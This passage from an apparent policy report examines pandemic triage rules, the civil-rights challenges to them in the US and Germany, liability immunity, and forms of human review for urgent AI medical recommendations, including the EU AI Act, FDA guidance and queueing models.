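Pittsburgh's policy does not specify how often the review should take place or who must respond to it. It also gives the reviewers no power to change the scoring rule, replace a triage officer or reopen a case. They can only report what they find, so a hospital that wants the review to have any effect should decide beforehand who must respond and by when. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) provided for some outside supervision by committing the state to monitor how hospitals used crisis standards and what effect the standards had.

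Outsiders also need basic figures about real triage, starting with how many cases a team decided. The accounts of Anchorage's triage team omit this number.

### Complaints to the US health department

In the United States, disability organisations took their objections to the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The office enforces federal laws against discrimination by states and hospitals that receive HHS funding. In a bulletin of 28 March 2020, it warned that these laws still applied during the pandemic. Hospitals could not refuse treatment because of stereotypes or judgements about a disabled person's quality of life, and had to assess each patient individually.

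A coalition of national advocacy groups filed nearly a dozen complaints about state rationing plans, according to The Arc's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar*. Local groups filed others.

| Place | Resolution | What the complaint attacked | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 8 April 2020 | A 2010 document that allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disability or moderate to severe dementia | The state disowned the document and promised not to adopt similar exclusions or age cutoffs |
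| Pennsylvania | 16 April 2020 | A list of impairments that lowered a patient's priority | The state removed the list and required individual assessments |
| Tennessee | 26 June 2020 | Exclusions for advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, brain injury, dementia and other conditions | The state removed the exclusions, stopped counting long-term life expectancy and protected patients' own ventilators |
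| Utah | 20 August 2020 | Exclusions for cystic fibrosis, dementia and other disabilities, and scores that counted conditions unrelated to surviving COVID-19 | The state made similar changes to Tennessee's and barred hospitals from pressing patients to refuse treatment |
| North Texas | 14 January 2021 | The region's guidelines for adults and children | The region banned exclusion lists and the use of long-term life expectancy |
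| New York | Not on HHS's list of resolutions | SOFA scores, narrow appeals and the reallocation of patients' own ventilators | None listed |

The first cases moved quickly. Alabama changed its position 15 days after the complaint against it, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates to 24 March. Pennsylvania took 13 days. North Texas took nearly six months from the date of Disability Rights Texas' *Complaint Regarding North Texas Mass Critical Care Guidelines for Adults and Children* (2020). The American Hospital Association reported that the January 2021 announcement also covered North Carolina, a council for Southwest Texas and the Indian Health Service. Arizona followed in May.

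Alabama's case was relatively easy to resolve quickly because the state mostly had to disown an old document. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) explains that the state had already issued new guidelines in February, but its 2010 document was still on some state web pages and it was unclear whether any of it still applied. Pennsylvania's 13-day resolution is more impressive because, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020), the state had to rewrite guidelines it was planning to use.

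Removing a list of disabilities is easier than making a severity score fair. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020), Tennessee agreed that doctors should make "reasonable modifications" to its main scoring tool when needed to score disabled patients accurately. This might be necessary with SOFA because its brain component depends partly on how well a patient answers questions, so someone who has never been able to speak can score 2 points when well. If an infection adds 6 points, the total is 8, which puts the patient in New York's yellow group. A patient who can speak and has the same organ damage from the infection would score 6 and be in the red group, which has higher priority.

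The adjustment is harder when the disability also affects the chance of survival. A patient with long-standing kidney disease may score points before becoming infected, but some of those points may reflect a lower chance of survival. The Southwest Texas Regional Advisory Council's *Hospital and ICU Pandemic Crisis Guidelines* (2021) tell hospitals to use clinical judgement instead of a score when a patient's usual condition would distort it. This protects the patient from a misleading score but brings back some of the discretion that scoring rules were meant to limit.

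Some of the changes addressed hidden rationing as well as formal triage. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) reports that Utah barred hospitals from imposing blanket do-not-resuscitate policies to save resources and from requiring patients to accept a particular end-of-life care plan as a condition of receiving services. These protections matter even if the state never declares a crisis, because doctors can pressure patients at any time.

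By 2021 the office had drawn general standards from these cases, and Pittsburgh's policy does not fit some of them well. HHS recommends considering only the risk of death before discharge or "imminently after" it, while Pittsburgh adds four points for an expected death within a year. The office's rules also generally forbid explicitly using age to lower someone's priority, even as one factor among many. A hospital can use age to approximate something it needs to measure, but must prove that it meets the conditions for this exception. Pittsburgh gives younger patients priority in a tie because they have had less chance to live through life's stages, and a hospital might struggle to defend this use of age as a necessary measurement.

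### The New York complaint and the Massachusetts revisions

Disability Rights New York filed its complaint against the state's 2015 guidelines on 7 April 2020. Nine days later, the New York Civil Liberties Union supported it in a letter, *OCR Complaint No. CU-20-379158* (2020). One of the letter's weaker points is its objection that the guidelines exclude patients on grounds of age and disability, because the adult exclusions cover conditions such as severe burns and some cardiac arrests, which few patients survive.

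The complaint made a much better argument about slow recovery. It said the guidelines would disqualify many disabled people because their existing conditions could make symptoms worse and recovery slower. The simulations of New York's time trials later confirmed that COVID-19 patients could lose their ventilators because they recovered slowly. The simulations did not test the effect on disabled patients separately, but the weakness the complainants had noticed also endangered many other patients.

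The letter also pointed out that New York's planners had not considered a ban on hospital visitors when they designed their limited appeals. In March 2020 the state suspended most visits, so a patient with dementia or an intellectual disability might have nobody to question a decision. In April the state allowed some of these patients to have support persons, but the NYCLU cited reports that hospitals were still turning support persons away. That June, the civil rights office resolved similar complaints in Connecticut after the state and a private hospital agreed to protect disabled patients' access to support persons.

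Massachusetts published its rules on 7 April 2020 and revised them 13 days later in response to objections from advocates for disabled people, older people and communities of color. After further objections, the state reconvened its working group in August with new members. The enlarged group included the heads of two disability organisations, the Disability Policy Consortium and the Statewide Independent Living Council. It published a draft on 6 October, allowed six days for comments and completed the final version on 20 October. That gave organisations very little time to consult their members, but hospitals were preparing for another winter surge.

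### Germany's rulings of 2021 and 2025

Germany had no triage law when the pandemic began. Nine disabled people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court in June 2020 that the lack of one left them at risk of discrimination, according to Human Rights Watch's *German Court Orders Protection of People with Disabilities in Triage Decisions* (2022). In July the Court refused to issue an emergency order because it saw no specific risk at the time that hospitals would run out of intensive care capacity. It decided the case 17 months later.

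The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021) upheld the complaints of eight of the nine complainants. They only had to show that they personally faced a real risk of being refused treatment, not that a hospital had refused them or inevitably would.

Doctors were relying on recommendations from the eight medical societies that had proposed the multiple-eyes principle. The Court accepted their main criterion, a patient's chance of surviving the current illness. But it found that the wording on other illnesses and frailty could lead doctors to count a disability against a patient. For example, many disabled people need help with daily life, so a doctor using a frailty scale might rate them as frailer than they are. The recommendations also had no legal force.

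The Court ordered lawmakers to act as soon as possible but let them choose the method. They could set criteria, require several people to make each decision, demand written records or improve training. They also had to avoid overburdening hospital staff and allow for the speed that emergency treatment requires.

Germany's parliament passed a law a year later, in December 2022. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the law allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree on the allocation. The law also set rules for documentation and supervision.

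The law went further than the Court had specified by forbidding hospitals to take treatment from one patient to give it to another. This ban would have ruled out time trials like those in New York and Pittsburgh. It protected disabled patients who might recover slowly, but it also made every first allocation final, even when doctors had known little about the patient at the time.

Fourteen doctors challenged the law with support from the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. On 23 September 2025 the Court declared it void, with two of the eight judges dissenting. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the notice in Germany's federal law gazette, gives the formal ground as a conflict with the constitutional right to practise an occupation. The federal parliament had no power to restrict that right in this way, because regulating triage was a matter for the states.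 The Court did not decide whether the criteria or the ban on reallocation were acceptable in themselves.

The ruling voided the law retroactively, so legally it had never existed, but the duty to protect disabled people remained. Two days after the Court published the decision, Germany's federal and state disability commissioners asked the states to agree on uniform rules (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen, *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). In April 2026, nearly six years after the first complaint, the German Disability Council was still calling for state legislation.

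The *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* proposes written reasons for each decision and a trained representative in each hospital to speak for disabled patients. It also proposes that doctors stop comparing patients' chances once each has a realistic prospect of surviving. This would prevent biased estimates from deciding who gets a bed. But a patient with a 30 per cent chance would then have the same claim as one with an 80 per cent chance, and the paper does not explain how doctors should choose between them.

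### Correcting rules before anyone uses them

| | American civil rights complaint | German constitutional complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 13 to 15 days in the fastest cases, nearly six months in North Texas | About 18 months to a ruling, and another year to a law that the Court later voided |
| Who used it | Mostly disability organisations | Disabled people personally at risk, and later doctors |
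| Reach | One state, region or agency at a time | The whole country, until the law became void |
| Help for a patient already refused treatment | None in these settlements | None |

The American route was faster because the office could negotiate. HHS describes the procedure it used in Utah as voluntary and "forward-looking". It closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the law, so states could change a plan without admitting fault. A family whose relative had died would have needed a different procedure. HHS did warn that it could still act against any hospital that applied Pennsylvania's revised plan in a discriminatory way.

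Negotiating with one state or region at a time also left gaps. CBS News' *Revised Pandemic Rationing Plan Protects Disabled Texans* quotes an advocate who welcomed the changes in two parts of Texas but warned that, without statewide rules, people elsewhere could still face discriminatory rationing. Germany's Court could impose a nationwide duty on lawmakers, but its later ruling showed how long a dispute over who has the power to make the rules can delay protection.

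These cases partly support the claim that people can correct published rules more effectively than individual decisions. Advocates got several written plans changed before anyone went without a ventilator because of them. There appears to be no public record of a successful appeal under crisis standards, but few hospitals openly carried out triage, so the comparison is uneven. The settlements improved the plans' wording, but they don't show that a triage officer using the new wording would have treated disabled patients more fairly.

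Publishing triage rules clearly made them easier to challenge. Anyone could read Pennsylvania's list of impairments, but nobody outside Elmhurst Hospital in Queens could have challenged its protocol until *Washington Post* reporters revealed it. The protocol, as the NYCLU describes it, let doctors decide not to resuscitate or ventilate COVID-19 patients, even against the wishes of the patient or family. A second doctor's agreement was preferable but not required.

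Correcting a rule can also leave doctors with less guidance, as it did when Oregon withdrew its guidelines. Tennessee and Utah replaced the criteria they removed, so hospitals there had something to use in the meantime.

Complaints worked best against faults that a reader could see in the text, such as an exclusion for dementia. Researchers needed patient data to show how many survivors New York's time trials would have removed from ventilators, or that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients. Publishing the rules helped here too, because researchers could apply them to old hospital records. But much of that work appeared after the first surge, too late to protect the patients in it. An AI system may have no written rules for an advocate to read and object to, so a hospital would need to test it on past patients and compare its errors between groups before anyone relies on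 it in an emergency.

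## Who is responsible for an urgent decision

Suppose a hospital refuses a man a ventilator and he dies. His daughter may want to know who had the power to decide otherwise, who can explain the decision to her, and who will compensate her if it was wrong. Three different people may hold these responsibilities, or nobody may hold them.

Authority is the power to make or change a decision. The University of Pittsburgh policy gives it to the triage officer. The officer can also explain the decision by going through the points, although the treating doctor may be the one who talks to the daughter. Liability is the legal risk of having to pay compensation or face punishment. It might fall on the officer or the hospital, or a law might remove it.

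AI advice can further separate authority, understanding and legal liability. A nurse may have the authority to dismiss a sepsis alert but be unable to explain why the program raised it, and may still face a lawsuit if the patient dies.

### New York's immunity law

In 2020 American lawmakers removed much of the legal risk of treating patients during the pandemic. A federal declaration protected people from most lawsuits over harm caused by ventilators, tests and certain other products they used against the disease. Congress protected volunteer health workers, and many states added their own protections.

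New York passed its Emergency or Disaster Treatment Protection Act in early April 2020 as part of the state budget. As Caraccio and colleagues explain, it gave doctors, administrators and hospital managers immunity from civil and criminal liability for harm resulting from the COVID-19 crisis. The immunity did not cover gross negligence, recklessness, intentional harm or deliberate criminal misconduct. But under another clause, decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or resources did not count as any of these.

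That clause mattered most for triage. If a doctor, without consulting anyone, took a ventilator from a recovering patient and gave it to someone else, a court in normal times might well find this reckless. Under the act, the doctor could reply that ventilators were in short supply. Earlier writers who supported immunity in emergencies had excluded this case because they thought removing one patient's breathing tube to benefit another was gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

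The state legislature narrowed the act in August 2020 to cover mainly the diagnosis and treatment of COVID-19, and repealed it in April 2021. Much of the pressure for repeal came from the families of people who had died in nursing homes, not from disputes over ventilators. In 2022 a state appeals court ruled that the repeal did not apply to earlier care. The repeal therefore did little for the families of patients in the first surge, but hospitals would face ordinary lawsuits in a future one unless lawmakers acted again.

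### Immunity with and without a protocol

Triage officers need some legal protection because they knowingly refuse some patients treatment that could save them, which malpractice law normally punishes. Courts judge malpractice by whether the doctor gave the patient competent care. A doctor who might have to defend each refusal in court could reasonably decline the job. Fear of lawsuits also gives doctors a reason to leave a shortage out of a patient's notes.

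Caraccio and colleagues accept that health workers who risked their own safety deserved immunity. No one knows how many would have refused to serve without it. New York's staff had been treating COVID-19 patients for weeks before the act passed, but that doesn't mean they would also have agreed, without immunity, to choose between patients.

Caraccio and colleagues object to immunity without a protocol. Because New York had not activated its guidelines, doctors had no official rule to follow and families had no rule to check a decision against, while the act kept most claims out of court. The paper compares this with *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1963 case in which the court refused to let a hospital make poor patients give up the right to sue for negligence in return for treatment. Caraccio and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals in 2020 were not trying to take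 rights away from patients, and that staff were taking risks to help them. But both arrangements took away patients' right to sue before anyone had harmed them.

A state could meet both concerns by making immunity depend on how a doctor reaches the decision. For example, it could protect anyone who followed its published rule and recorded the reasons. If an officer correctly applied New York's time trials and so took a ventilator from a patient who would have recovered, the officer would be safe from lawsuits and the state would have to defend the rule. But this condition would have been unfair to New York's doctors in 2020, who had no active rule to follow. A fairer condition would be one that doctors can meet without waiting for the state, such as consulting a colleague and writing down what was scarce and why one patient came first.

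### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The article is mainly about authority and understanding, and does not settle who compensates a patient.

According to *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, a guide to the adopted law, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The hospital or other organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

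Neither set of duties mentions time. A hospital could train a nurse and give her the authority to overrule an alert, yet leave her too busy to examine the patient. A regulator might treat time as part of the necessary support, but the text does not make this explicit. The provision on automation bias is also weak. In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it aims to enable people to "remain aware" of the bias, but training did not stop wrong suggestions from misleading the doctors in the Pakistani trial. The power to reverse an output also does not help when the system fails to raise an alert.

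Triage of emergency patients is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, as are evaluating emergency calls and dispatching emergency services, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A listed system can still be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and its developer documents that assessment. This may be why the European Commission wrote only that triage systems "may qualify" in its draft guidelines, as quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A developer would find it hard to argue that a program that decides which emergency patients doctors see first poses no significant risk.

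A ward deterioration alert would more probably count as high-risk by another route, as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. The program that recommends disconnecting a company's server would probably not be high-risk, because the Act does not treat components used only for cybersecurity as safety components.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

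| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| A product under Annex I, such as a medical device that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| A model already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| A model already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

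If a triage program is also a medical device, its developer must follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the earlier date still seems to apply because Annex III still lists the use. The exemption for existing models could matter more. If a company sells the first copy of a program in November 2027, private hospitals could keep buying the same program for years without Article 14 applying to it.

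### The FDA and the rushed clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must work from ordinary medical information and must not analyse images or signals such as a heart trace. It must support a professional's judgement without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

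The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains why urgent software fails this last condition, known as Criterion 4. A professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the advice. According to the guidance, automation bias also increases in urgent situations because people cannot adequately consider other information. The FDA's examples include alarms for sepsis and stroke, and a program that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating. Such software remains a medical device, so its developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

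The FDA also regulated urgent software under its 2022 guidance, but it treated urgency as part of Criterion 3, the condition about supporting a professional's judgement. It moved the test to Criterion 4 on 6 January 2026, then reissued the guidance on 29 January to remove leftover references to Criterion 3. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed.

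The move does keep urgent software out of a new concession. The FDA no longer plans to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Urgent software fails one of those conditions, Criterion 4. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) illustrated the difference with paired examples in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

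| FDA does not plan to enforce device rules | FDA will still regulate the software |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event | Predicting the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Recommending care for chronic low back pain | Recommending care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicting death during an operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action |

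A program that predicts heart attacks over the next week would fall between the two columns. Covington points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

The FDA cites one conference paper from 2004 for its claim that urgency increases automation bias. The later pathology and trauma experiments only partly support that claim. The FDA's conclusion is still sound, because many clinicians in the trauma experiment had moved on before the advice appeared, and a clinician who does that is not reviewing the advice either.

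Europe will therefore require human oversight of some software that the FDA thinks clinicians will rarely have time to check. The two approaches differ less in practice, since high-risk systems in Europe must also meet standards for accuracy and risk management, and American doctors still decide whether to act on an alert. But the FDA's reasoning is a better starting point for urgent advice because it does not treat a hurried approval as a reason to trust the software.

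### Feeling responsible for a drone crash

Software can also limit a reviewer's choices. This may prevent mistakes, but it may also leave the reviewer feeling that the decision belonged to someone else. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people recruited online, who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. Thirty seconds into each video, something went wrong, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

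A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. It always left the correct action available, except in the tenth flight, when the researchers made every action lead to a crash so that everyone would experience at least one bad outcome. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how morally responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

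People whom the AI system limited to one action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had understood less and contributed less to the outcome. Having two, four or six choices made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. The AI system improved safety only when it limited people to one action. Those participants decided faster and more accurately, but participants with two choices did no better than those with six.

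The groups did not differ significantly in how they judged the developer's responsibility. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI system's responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six choices.

The single-choice group may have felt less responsible partly because they had caused fewer crashes. Their one action was always safe in the first nine flights, while the others could crash the drone through their own mistakes. The participants were not drone experts, and no real drone was at risk. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, and that feeling can be mistaken. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, yet participants with several useless actions accepted more responsibility than those with one.

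A designer could exploit this by offering choices that make no difference. Faas and colleagues call these pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy the AI Act. Rejecting every action was probably a pseudo-choice, since it could not save the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. A nurse who can accept or dismiss an alert but has no time to look at the patient has a similar choice, yet the hospital's records will still show that she made a decision.

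### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person closest to the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it.

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for a harm only if they contributed to it and understood enough about the situation. Faas and colleagues apply these two conditions to oversight. Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert after seven false ones. She meets the first condition, because a different choice might have helped the patient. She may not meet the second if nothing distinguished this alert from the others. The managers who kept a system that was wrong seven times out of eight had better information and could have changed the system.

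Law professor Nicholson Price sees a similar problem in American oversight of medical AI. According to The Regulatory Review, Price argues that national rules and hospitals' own testing both end up relying on clinicians as the final safeguard. Smaller and poorer hospitals often lack the staff to test AI systems themselves, so they depend on clinicians the most. Their clinicians also tend to be the most rushed.

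Hospitals still need to name a person responsible for an urgent decision. If nobody has authority over an alert, nobody can stop it, and the family has nobody to ask. When a whole group is responsible, it can easily happen that no one in it takes responsibility. A person who knows beforehand that they must answer for a decision also has a reason to complain if they lack the time or information to make it.

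The three kinds of responsibility can be divided among different parties. The nurse can have the authority to act on an alert, and can explain what she found at the bedside. A senior manager can answer for choosing the system, setting its threshold and deciding how many alerts each nurse receives. The hospital or the developer can pay compensation without the family having to prove that the nurse was at fault. Protecting the nurse without making the manager answerable would repeat New York's mistake. The nurse should still be liable for her own carelessness, such as dismissing an alert without looking at a patient she had time to see.

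## Choosing a form of human review for urgent AI recommendations

A nurse in charge of an AI system's alerts could approve each alert before anyone acts on it, check it soon afterwards, or look through a sample of old alerts once a month. The best choice depends on how much harm a delay does, how well she can tell good advice from bad, and how many alerts she receives.

### How long a review can take

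A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how delay and accuracy interact. Suppose an AI program recommends an emergency treatment and a nurse reviews the recommendation before staff act.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the recommendation is wrong | 0.10 |
| c | Share of wrong recommendations that the nurse catches | 0.6 |
| f | Share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns | 0.02 |
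| h | Added risk of death for each minute of waiting | 0.002 |
| T | Minutes that the review takes | To be found |

If every loss counts equally, so that a wrong decision is as bad as a death from delay, review before action helps only when

pc − (1 − p)f > hT

Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and the nurse catches 60 of them. She also overturns 18 of the 900 correct ones, so her review prevents 42 deaths overall. Each minute of waiting leads to two more deaths per 1,000 patients, so the review does more harm than good if it takes longer than 21 minutes.

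| Advice that is wrong | Errors caught | Correct advice overturned | Longest useful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 21 minutes |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 7.5 minutes |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 5.5 minutes |
| 10% | 60% | 7% | None |

Small changes in f matter because most of the advice is correct, so the nurse has many more chances to spoil a good recommendation than to stop a bad one. The more accurate the AI system is, the less time a review can take before it does more harm than good. If p falls below f ÷ (c + f), which is about 3 per cent in the original example, even an instant review does more harm than good.

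Real reviewers may do worse than this nurse. The clinicians in the trauma experiment caught about half of the wrong recommendations and rejected a third of the right ones. At those rates, review would break even only if the AI were wrong 40 per cent of the time. For the doctors in the mock intensive care ward, the figure is 26 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the rejections may have been reasonable and many of the trauma clinicians never really reviewed the advice.

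The most doubtful assumption is that every loss counts equally. If only one wrong decision in ten led to a death, the limit of 21 minutes would shrink to about two. The danger of waiting also rarely rises evenly, since a patient who cannot breathe may die within minutes, while one with early sepsis may lose little in the first ten. The model also keeps c fixed, although a nurse with 20 seconds will probably catch fewer errors than one with five minutes. Nurses may also catch fewer errors when errors are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, cites research on this effect. The model covers only the recommendations a program makes, so it leaves out patients who needed an alert but didn't get one.

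A hospital that wants to use the model has to measure c and f. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends planting known faults and recording how many the reviewer finds. It also recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong, since someone who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing it. On a busy ward, planted cases would take time from real patients, and staff might treat someone because of a fake alert, so a hospital should probably use them in practice sessions.

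### The queue for one reviewer

A recommendation may also have to wait before the reviewer opens it, and T has to include that wait. If one reviewer averaged 102 seconds per case, the median in the Washington simulation, that person could clear about 35 cases an hour. In the standard mathematical model of a queue with a single server, the mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review, in hours, is

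1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can clear per hour − cases arriving per hour)

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean total time | Cases taking more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 30 | 85% | 11 minutes | 41% |
| 34 | 96% | 46 minutes | 81% |

Increasing arrivals from 30 cases an hour to 34 makes the delay four times as long, even though the reviewer can still clear more cases than arrive. Cases come in clusters, and a reviewer who is busy 96 per cent of the time has almost no chance to catch up after a cluster. At 30 cases an hour, review would still be worth the delay in the original example, where the limit is 21 minutes. It would not be worth it if the nurse overturned 5 per cent of the correct advice. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the mean delay at 34 cases an hour from 46 minutes to just over two.

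The calculation assumes that cases arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order, never takes breaks, and doesn't speed up or become less careful when the queue is long.

The 102-second figure is a weak assumption. It is a median, and some of the Washington cases took much longer, so the mean was probably higher. If the mean were three minutes, a reviewer could clear 20 cases an hour, and if 20 arrived each hour, the backlog would grow without limit. The 102 seconds also excludes the time spent collecting the facts, which took a median of 227 seconds per patient in an earlier stage of the Washington project. A reviewer who also had to collect the facts would clear about 11 cases an hour.

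The assumption of steady arrivals also fails in emergencies. In the New York City records that Walsh and colleagues used for their 2023 simulation, patients were using 28 per cent of the ventilators two weeks before the simulated crisis and 78 per cent five days before it. Alerts can rise even faster when software produces them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a burst of AI activity could produce more warnings at once than staff can handle, and proposes that companies measure how long people take to review and fix each correctly flagged problem.

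An AI system may also become less reliable just as the queue grows, for example when a new disease causes both problems. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation, in which a manager sends a case to a person only if its risk exceeds a threshold. The best policy is to raise the threshold as the queue lengthens, so that people see only the riskiest cases, and to lower it when the AI becomes less reliable. If the workload is too heavy for a given level of unreliability, no threshold can keep decisions safe without the queue growing endlessly. The model assumes that the manager always knows how reliable the AI is. In a real emergency, staff might learn this only weeks later, when they could compare predictions with outcomes.

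A thorough review of one case can also delay others. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the extra waiting that each minute of review causes for everyone else in the queue. Given this delay, a reviewer should check a case only if its risk is above a certain level, and spend only slightly longer on cases with much higher risk.

### Five forms of review

Some proposals base the form of review on risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends that people take part in decisions when risk is medium or high and only supervise the system when risk is low. It acknowledges that this can delay urgent decisions. In an emergency, risk alone is a poor guide because the patients in most danger could get the slowest check. Hospital planners also considered how much time staff had and whether they could reverse a decision, and their plans suggest five forms of review for AI.

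| Form of review | Hospital device it copies | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | The University of California committee's check of every reallocation | Few cases, decisions that are hard to reverse, and time for a proper check | A queue builds up, or the reviewer approves without checking |
| A rule approved in advance, with review of exceptions | The scoring rule, with appeals for errors in the score | Many similar cases and very little time | The rule does not suit the new emergency, or nobody notices an exception |
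| Provisional action with a review deadline | Temporary ventilation and time trials | Actions that staff can reverse, at a volume they can review in time | Nobody reviews the case in time, or reversing the action is harder than expected |
| A separate on-call reviewer | The triage officer | Local staff have a conflict of duties or too few cases to justify their own reviewer, and there are a few minutes to spare | The reviewer lacks local knowledge, or staff act without the reviewer's decision |
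| Sampled audit | Retrospective review and Pittsburgh's equity review | Too many cases, or too little time, to check each one, and limited harm from a single error | It comes too late for the person affected and can miss rare errors |

Of the five forms of review, only the on-call reviewer appears to have been tested in an urgent AI system in use in 2025 or 2026, with published results showing how the review itself performed. The evidence for the other four comes from hospital plans, mathematical models and experiments.

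### Approving every case

Having a reviewer approve each case gives the most protection when errors are serious and the reviewer is good at finding them. California's 30-minute target for checking a reallocation would be too slow for the patient in the first example, where the limit was 21 minutes. The target is more reasonable before a reallocation, because the patient already on the ventilator keeps it during the check.

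*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) offers a formula for what share of an AI system's actions people should review. It compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, and assumes that unreviewed errors lead to further errors. In the book's example, if the expected harm is about 30 per cent of the cost of a review, people should review about a fifth of the actions. If the expected harm is greater than the cost, they should review everything. The book acknowledges that nobody has measured the quantities in the formula for a real system. The formula also has no separate term for harm from waiting. In an emergency, that harm is part of the cost of a review, and including it could reverse the advice for the most urgent cases.

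Better tools can shorten the review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check court cases that the defendant has not answered, such as debt claims. The assistant made reviewers more accurate and saved 24 to 34 per cent of their time. If a tool saved the same share of time for the reviewer who takes 102 seconds per case, the mean delay at 34 cases an hour would fall from 46 minutes to three to five minutes. But court files are not urgent and already contain the facts, so the saving at a bedside could be much smaller.

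Faster review is not always more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for people checking the work of an AI system that operates a computer. Participants found errors sooner and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy hardly improved. In the model, such a display would reduce T without raising c. That helps if delay was the problem, but reviewers' added confidence could lead a hospital to think they were catching more errors than before.

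### Approving a rule in advance

When an emergency leaves too little time for a competent review, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends setting limits in advance and letting the machine act within them. Putting such a case in a review queue would only create the appearance of a check. For example, a company could decide that its security program may disconnect any office computer immediately but needs human approval before disconnecting the payment server.

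People then review only the exceptions, so the program needs a way to recognise them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes one method. For each case, the program lists every answer it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. It uses the answer if there is exactly one, and a person decides if there are none or several.

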